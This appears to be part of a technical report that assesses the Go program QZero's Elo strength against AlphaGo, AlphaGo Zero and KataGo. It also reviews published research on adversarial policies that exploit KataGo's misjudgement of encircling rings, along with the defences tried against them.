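For a win rate of 80%, p / (1 − p) is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The logarithm of 4 is 0.602, so the lead is about 241 points.

| Lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 241 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A short match gives only a rough rating. After 80 wins in 100 games, the true win rate could easily be anywhere from 71% to 87%, a lead of 155 to 325 Elo points. If one player wins every game, the Elo formula gives an infinite lead. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol shows only that it was at least about 600 points stronger.

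The formula also assumes that one number can describe a player's strength. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A is rated 482 points above C and should beat C 94% of the time. Real players don't always fit this pattern, since C may play especially well against A's style.

### Ratings from different pools

Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a club would not change any of the predictions. The absolute numbers depend on a convention, such as the starting rating for newcomers, and each pool of players has its own. For example, a 1 dan amateur has about 2,100 points in the European Go Federation's system, while a 5 dan amateur has 2,000 to 2,100 points on the scale used in the estimate for QZero.

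Ratings from two pools can be compared only if at least one player has played in both. If a program is rated 2,050 in one pool and 1,750 in the other, the second scale is probably about 300 points lower. A single shared player gives an unreliable estimate, though, because it may do unusually well against the players in one of the pools.

### QZero's rank

QZero's rating comes from games against people. After about five months of training, Liu and Wang tested it on an unnamed online Go platform. The platform has 27 ranks, from 18 kyu at the bottom to 9 dan at the top, and matches players by rank. QZero played without a handicap under Chinese rules. It used no search and always played the move with the highest value from its network. Its rank settled at 5 dan.

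A settled rank is reasonable evidence of strength, because a player who keeps winning normally moves up to stronger opponents. But Liu and Wang do not give the number of games, the results or the time limits. They also don't explain how they converted 5 dan into an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. Estimating a rating to within 50 points takes about 185 games against evenly matched opponents with known ratings. Twenty games give an estimate only to within about 150 points.

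They report no matches against known programs either. A platform's ranks can drift as its players come and go, whereas a program keeps the same strength if its version and settings are fixed, and other researchers can repeat the match.

### Is QZero as strong as AlphaGo?

In their abstract, Liu and Wang call QZero's performance "comparable to that of AlphaGo". They base this on a rating of about 2,200 for AlphaGo without search, citing the 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues. But that paper lists 1,517 for the policy network without search. Its closest rating to 2,200 is 2,177, for a version that searched without rollouts. Liu and Wang may have confused the two versions.

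AlphaGo had another raw network, the policy that Silver and colleagues improved through self-play. They did not list its rating, but its results against two rated opponents allow an estimate.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Win rate | Lead | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained policy | 1,517 | Over 80% | At least 241 | About 1,760 |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 85% | 301 | About 1,600 |

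(The second estimate assumes that Pachi was equally strong in this match and in the tournament that produced its rating.)

Both estimates are far below 2,200, so the error understates QZero's strength relative to AlphaGo's raw network. If the scales matched, QZero would be 240 to 500 points ahead of the self-play policy and would win 80% to 95% of their games.

There is no good reason to think AlphaGo's and QZero's rating scales match. AlphaGo's ratings come mostly from games between programs and QZero's from games against amateurs online, with no known opponent in common. A 300-point difference between the scales could erase most of QZero's lead or nearly double it, depending on its direction.

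Ranks give a rough cross-check. Silver and colleagues note that Pachi held a rank of 2 dan on the KGS Go server, so a network that beats it 85% of the time would probably rank at about 3 dan there. QZero's 5 dan rank is higher, but some platforms award dan ranks more generously than others. QZero is probably at least as strong as AlphaGo's raw policy, though the evidence is thin.

A direct test would be easy because Pachi is open source. Anyone with QZero's network could repeat the match that AlphaGo's policy played against Pachi, with Pachi running 100,000 simulations per move. If QZero won 95 games out of 100, its network would almost certainly be stronger than AlphaGo's. A score of 85 would support the claim that they are about equal.

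The full AlphaGo program is clearly stronger than QZero, even without a shared scale to compare them. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, while QZero played at about the level of 5 dan amateurs. The claim that QZero is comparable to AlphaGo is therefore defensible only if AlphaGo plays without search, which it never did in its famous matches.

### QZero next to AlphaGo Zero and professionals

Liu and Wang also compare QZero with AlphaGo Zero and with top professionals, whose ratings they take from the Go Ratings website.

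| Player | Search during play? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's human-trained policy | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo's self-play policy | No | About 1,600 to 1,760 (estimate) |
| QZero | No | 2,000 to 2,100 (estimate from online rank) |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | No | 3,055 |
| Top professionals | | 3,600 to 3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's raw network is rated about 1,000 points above QZero. Taken literally, the ratings imply that QZero would win about one game in 330. The rating scales are uncertain, but that uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap is weaker evidence about the training methods, because AlphaGo Zero's network was about twice as deep and trained on far more hardware. Either difference could explain part of the gap, as could the search that supplied AlphaGo Zero's training targets.

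Even AlphaGo Zero's raw network was at least 545 points below the top professionals, so on these figures it was not superhuman. With search, the same network was at least 1,385 points above them.

### What search adds during play

A raw network does the same amount of calculation for every position, whether the board is empty or four groups in a fight are short of liberties. Search can do more calculation for the fight.

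Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Under the Elo formula, the network without search would be expected to win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. That gap is too large to measure by playing the two against each other, so the figure depends on a chain of matches against opponents of intermediate strength.

Results from the other programs in this report show roughly how the gain depends on the amount of search. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of search, starting from a single evaluation.

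| Program | Simulations per move | Total gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 | 566 | About 65 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 | 693 | About 80 |
| Braun's chess program | 100,000 | 1,593 | About 95 |
| ELF OpenGo (Go) | Twice the opponent's number | 191 | 191 |

The ELF OpenGo figure comes from Tian's tests of doubled search, in which the side that searched more won 75% of its games on average. The figure may be higher than the others because the game is different, or because the network played against itself. Both sides shared the same misjudgements and differed only in how much they searched, so doubling the search might gain less against an unrelated opponent.

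Liu and Wang did not test QZero with search, although they acknowledge that search can make a raw network much stronger. A search could use QZero's highest action value to evaluate a position and its softmax probabilities to choose candidate moves. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 100 simulations per move would add about 430 points. Learned values have already improved AlphaZero-style searches on small boards. But a search guided by the softmax would rarely consider moves that QZero underrates, where search could help most.

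### Trading training for search

A builder with more computing power can train the network for longer or let it search more during play. Training can replace much of the search. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, using a single evaluation per move, was only 89 points below the full AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui, which used a large search. In chess, Leela's policy output without search came within 178 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

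These comparisons show that the best choice between more training and more search depends on how much the finished program will play, because training is done once while search takes compute at every move. They don't show how much search a given amount of training can replace, because the newer networks also had better designs.

QZero's training took about 1,050 GPU-days, or 91 million GPU-seconds. At the previous section's rough speed of 4,000 evaluations per second, a search of 1,600 positions takes 0.4 seconds. The GPU time used for training would therefore be enough for about 227 million searched moves, or 1.8 million games if the program makes 125 moves per game. For someone who wants a strong opponent for a few hundred games, it makes sense to add search before training for another five months. Longer training might be better for a website that serves millions of players at once.

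### Why beating old versions can mislead

Earlier versions of the same program are the most convenient opponents during training because they are always available and close in strength. But a program can keep beating them without getting much better at Go.

One reason is that wins can go in circles. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 in 80% of games, version 3 beats version 2 equally often, and version 1 beats version 3 equally often. Testing each version only against the one before it would show a rating gain of 241 points each time. If version 4 then played just like version 1, it would be rated 723 points higher without being any stronger.

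Testing the latest version against all earlier ones, as in QZero's evaluation, would expose such a circle, but not a mistake that every version shares. If no version has learned to attack a certain kind of weak group, none will take advantage when the latest version leaves one behind.

The measured gain of AlphaGo's self-play policy may be inflated. The policy scored over 80% against the human-trained policy it started from, which is a lead of at least 241 Elo points. Its result against Pachi, an outside opponent, implies that the lead is only about 80 points. Pachi's settings could explain part of the difference, but the difference would also be expected if the policy had partly learned to exploit weaknesses in closely related policies.

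In *KataGo V1.3*, a post on a Go forum, lightvector, who wrote KataGo, reported that a new network had gained "another 100ish Elo" over the previous week's network, "at least in self-play testing". A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games against that particular network.

Another problem with QZero's progress curve is that it tracks a different way of playing from the one Liu and Wang tested against people. The curve's evaluators pick moves at random from the softmax probabilities, as in training, whereas QZero always played its top choice online. As the network learns to tell good moves from bad ones, its random choices include fewer bad moves, which alone is enough to beat older, more erratic versions. The curve could therefore keep rising for some time after the network's top choices had stopped improving, although QZero may well have still been improving.

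A builder can avoid most of these problems with a small, regular test against outside programs whose versions and settings never change. The network should play its top move, as it will in real games. If both programs do this, they would repeat the same game, so the test needs varied opening positions, with each program playing every opening once as Black and once as White. If the score against old versions keeps rising while the score against the outside programs stays flat, the program is mostly learning to beat itself.

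### How strong KataGo is in 2026

KataGo, the main search-based program compared with QZero, has kept improving since the training run Wu described. In release notes from May 2026, KataGo's developers invite volunteers to donate spare GPU time to its public training run.

The best recent evidence of KataGo's strength against people is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he started with two black stones on the board. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, and the handicap and a time advantage were meant to give both sides about the same chance of winning.

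The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reported the conditions in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. The newspaper values the two stones at about 17 points of territory.

After losing the first game badly, Shin opened the second with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, though he said afterwards that he had thought he was losing at one stage. He won the third by 11.5 points. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes that game as a contest for territory without fierce fighting in the middle.

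The Korean journalist 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game and notes that the game was played with a handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) overstates the result by calling him the first human to defeat KataGo, since amateurs had already beaten it by exploiting a blind spot.

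Three games are too few to estimate the odds precisely, because a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 22% of the time. But the match suggests that two stones, together with the time limits, make the contest reasonably close.

A modest lead in territory is compatible with the enormous Elo gaps between professionals and programs, because Elo depends on how often a player wins, not on the margin. If a 17-point head start makes the match even, KataGo gains about 17 points on Shin over a whole game. With roughly 125 moves each, that is about a seventh of a point per move. Without the head start, these small gains almost always add up to a win.

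KataGo now also has a transformer network, the design used in large language models. Its earlier networks relied mainly on convolution, which needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. In a transformer, each point can use information from every other point within a single layer. This should help with ladders and with large groups whose safety depends on stones far away.

AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network. The company's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, with the same number of simulations and at almost the same speed. The company gives no match results and has an interest in praising its own product, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The change would not be limited to programs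 that search, since a Q network could use a transformer too.

Playing against KataGo's free networks would also be a good way to measure QZero's strength. A tester could start with KataGo limited to one evaluation per move, then weaken it with older networks or strengthen it with more simulations until each program won about half the games. This would place QZero on a scale that other researchers could reproduce. It would also show how much of KataGo's advantage remains without search.

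## Looking for weaknesses that self-play leaves

A high rating shows that a player beats the opponents it has met, not that it plays almost perfectly. The board game Awari is simple enough for computers to work out perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts how Romein and Bal used a database of perfect play to test Marvin and Softwari, two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. Marvin chose a correct move in only 82% of cases, and Softwari in 87%.

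Self-play corrects a network's errors only in positions that its games reach. If the network overrates a shape that neither side ever builds, no game provides evidence against the estimate. KataGo had learned from about 57 million games when researchers found a shape that it badly misjudges but human amateurs handle easily.

### Average strength and exploitability

*Exploitability* is the score that the best possible opponent achieves against a player, minus the score that perfect play would guarantee. If a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1 and the players alternate colours, perfect play guarantees an average of 0, so the exploitability is 2w − 1, where w is the share of games the best opponent wins. A player that loses 90% of its games to that opponent has an exploitability of 0.8, even if it beats everyone else. Its Elo rating could still be high, because Elo averages over the opponents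 in a pool.

By this definition, almost any program that plays without randomness has the worst possible exploitability. In its online games, QZero always chose the move with the highest value, so it always gave the same reply to the same position. An opponent who finds one winning game with each colour can win every later game by repeating those moves. Unless QZero plays perfectly whenever it has the winning side, its exploitability is 1.

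Two more useful questions are how much computation it takes to find a winning opponent, and whether that opponent needs an exact sequence of moves or has a method that works in many games. A successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attack may exist.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a KataGo network and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

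A random player loses every game to a strong one, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. Tromp-Taylor scoring counts even stones that could not avoid capture, so the area around them belonged to neither player. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won. After its last move, KataGo predicted that it would win by 135 points on average, although passing would lose by 86. When KataGo played without search, this attacker beat it in 99.9% of games after 20 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute.

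Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker found a more serious weakness.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Suppose White has a small clump of stones in one quarter of the board, and Black surrounds it with a closed ring. White then builds a wider wall around the ring, leaving it only a few liberties. Black can usually save the ring by capturing the clump or breaking through the wall, but when KataGo plays Black, it moves elsewhere until it is too late. White then fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring.

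KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker wins despite playing badly in general. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
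| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 simulations to 10 million cuts the attacker's lead from about 620 Elo points to 160. KataGo gains about 40 points per doubling of search, compared with 65 to 190 for the programs in the previous section. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

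The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone to break a ring, without changing which groups were alive or what the best moves were. Many KataGo networks then evaluated the board very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information about them travels around the ring. A ring with four liberties could then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has confirmed it.

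### Other programs and human attackers

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either program and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. These rates are low, but a normal player of its strength would have practically no chance of winning.

People can adapt the method better. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the project and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot available on KGS, and won another after giving it a nine-stone handicap. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have used the method against other programs, so it does not depend on one network or an exact sequence of moves.

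### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training a new attacker against each.

Wu had introduced the first one himself. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker.

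For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which they trained from scratch by self-play.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
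|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back in the same place. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Wu added examples of this attack and of the newer ring attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May network still lost to another variation of the ring attack.

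The arms race gave some protection. A separate attacker won 81% of its games when the defended program used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defended program also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo network it started from.

The transformer result is harder to compare, because its attacker used almost five times as much training compute as the transformer. But the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, also won 2.5% of its games against the transformer, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against an opponent with the same blind spots does little to make a program explore them.

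They also found that finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, but nine rounds were not enough.

### What has changed since 2024

The earlier transformer was also strong but lost to these attacks, so the strength of KataGo's new transformer networks does not show that they judge rings correctly. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks among the known flaws of programs trained like AlphaZero.

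*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, now considers the top programs beatable. On a livestream in August, he described winning by playing messy, seemingly foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones. This is a professional's opinion, not a match result.

Shin Jin-seo needed two handicap stones to make his 2026 match with KataGo close, whereas Pelrine had beaten KataGo while giving it nine. KataGo had trained for years in between, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show how misleading average strength can be when an opponent knows a specific weakness.

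### Ladders

Ladders, the long forced chases that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, are a milder weakness. The 2025 life-and-death study notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs can get ladders wrong even with thousands of simulations per move.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether networks contain any information about ladders. The researchers collected 1,655,000 examples from human games, half ending in escape and half in capture. They trained a small extra output to recognise ladders from the signals inside an already trained network. The result agreed with ELF OpenGo's finding that such networks struggle to recognise ladders fully.

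Self-play with random moves makes the outcome of a ladder hard to learn. If a ladder takes 40 moves and each player continues it 90% of the time, only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of such ladders reach the end. QZero's one-step targets can combine parts of different games, so QZero doesn't need a complete ladder in any single game. But the result still has to pass back through 40 updates, each delayed by the slow target network.

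KataGo avoids the problem because its input includes the results of ladders. Wu also added many variations of difficult openings to KataGo's training. QZero uses neither fix. Both work, but someone has to notice each weakness first.

### Would a single Q network be safer?

Liu and Wang tested QZero against earlier versions of itself and people online, but not against an opponent trained to beat it.

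The best reason to expect fewer weaknesses is the randomness of QZero's training games. They reach many positions that careful players would avoid, and the replay buffer lets the network train on those positions repeatedly. Q-learning can also learn from mistakes that the opponent failed to punish, as long as the network gives the right reply a high value.

However, random mistakes rarely produce a long plan. Suppose a trap needs ten preparatory moves, each of which seems to lower the chance of winning by two percentage points. At QZero's temperature, each is about 7% as likely as the best move, so the chance of playing all ten is at most 0.07¹⁰, or about 3 in a trillion, while the buffer holds only about 500,000 games. Real traps can take many forms, which makes them more likely than this, but the network's value estimates don't favor them. A network that rates the ring as safe for Black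 will also rate the encirclement as wasted moves for White.

The lack of search matters most when QZero plays, because it can choose an overrated move without checking the opponent's reply. One of KataGo's older networks, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random, because it passed too early. With just four simulations per move, it became much harder to beat this way. QZero trained under the same scoring rules, and its input doesn't show whether the opponent has just passed, so premature passing is an obvious weakness to check for.

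Search during training is less clearly an advantage here, since KataGo trained with search and still missed the ring. QZero's reward may add a different risk, because its bonus for winning by more points encourages QZero to take territory rather than make defensive moves that look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found that an early KataGo network sometimes escaped their attacks by making such moves when far ahead.

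QZero is probably easier to exploit than a program that searches. Its network is also similar to those that misjudge rings of stones in other programs, and neither its random games nor its replay buffer directly addresses that error.

### How to test QZero

The test that takes the least compute involves no training. A researcher could give QZero pairs of positions that differ only in whether a stone completes a ring, and compare its highest action values. A set of ladders, half of which work, would show whether QZero can distinguish working ladders from failing ones. Solved life-and-death problems would provide more test positions. QZero could then play the published attackers and simple opponents that move at random or copy its moves.

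A full test would freeze QZero and train a new attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did, starting with early versions of QZero. Because QZero plays without search or randomness, the attacker's search could predict its replies exactly, and the attacker could win by memorising a single game. To prevent this, the games should start from many different openings, with separate ones kept for the final test.

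Training the ring attacker against KataGo took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The same share of QZero's training compute would be about 147 GPU-days, or $320 at the rate Braun paid for GPU time for his chess program. The first checks for premature passing should cost far less.

The attacker must also lose to players that QZero beats. Otherwise it may win simply because it is better at Go, which would be unsurprising against a 5 dan program. To test whether Q-learning makes a difference, the researcher could repeat the attack on an older KataGo network that plays without search and wins about half its games against QZero. If the attacker needs more compute to reach a 90% win rate against QZero than against KataGo, that would be evidence that QZero's more varied training offers some protection. Repeating both attacks with a small search added to each defender would show how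 much of the weakness comes from playing without search.
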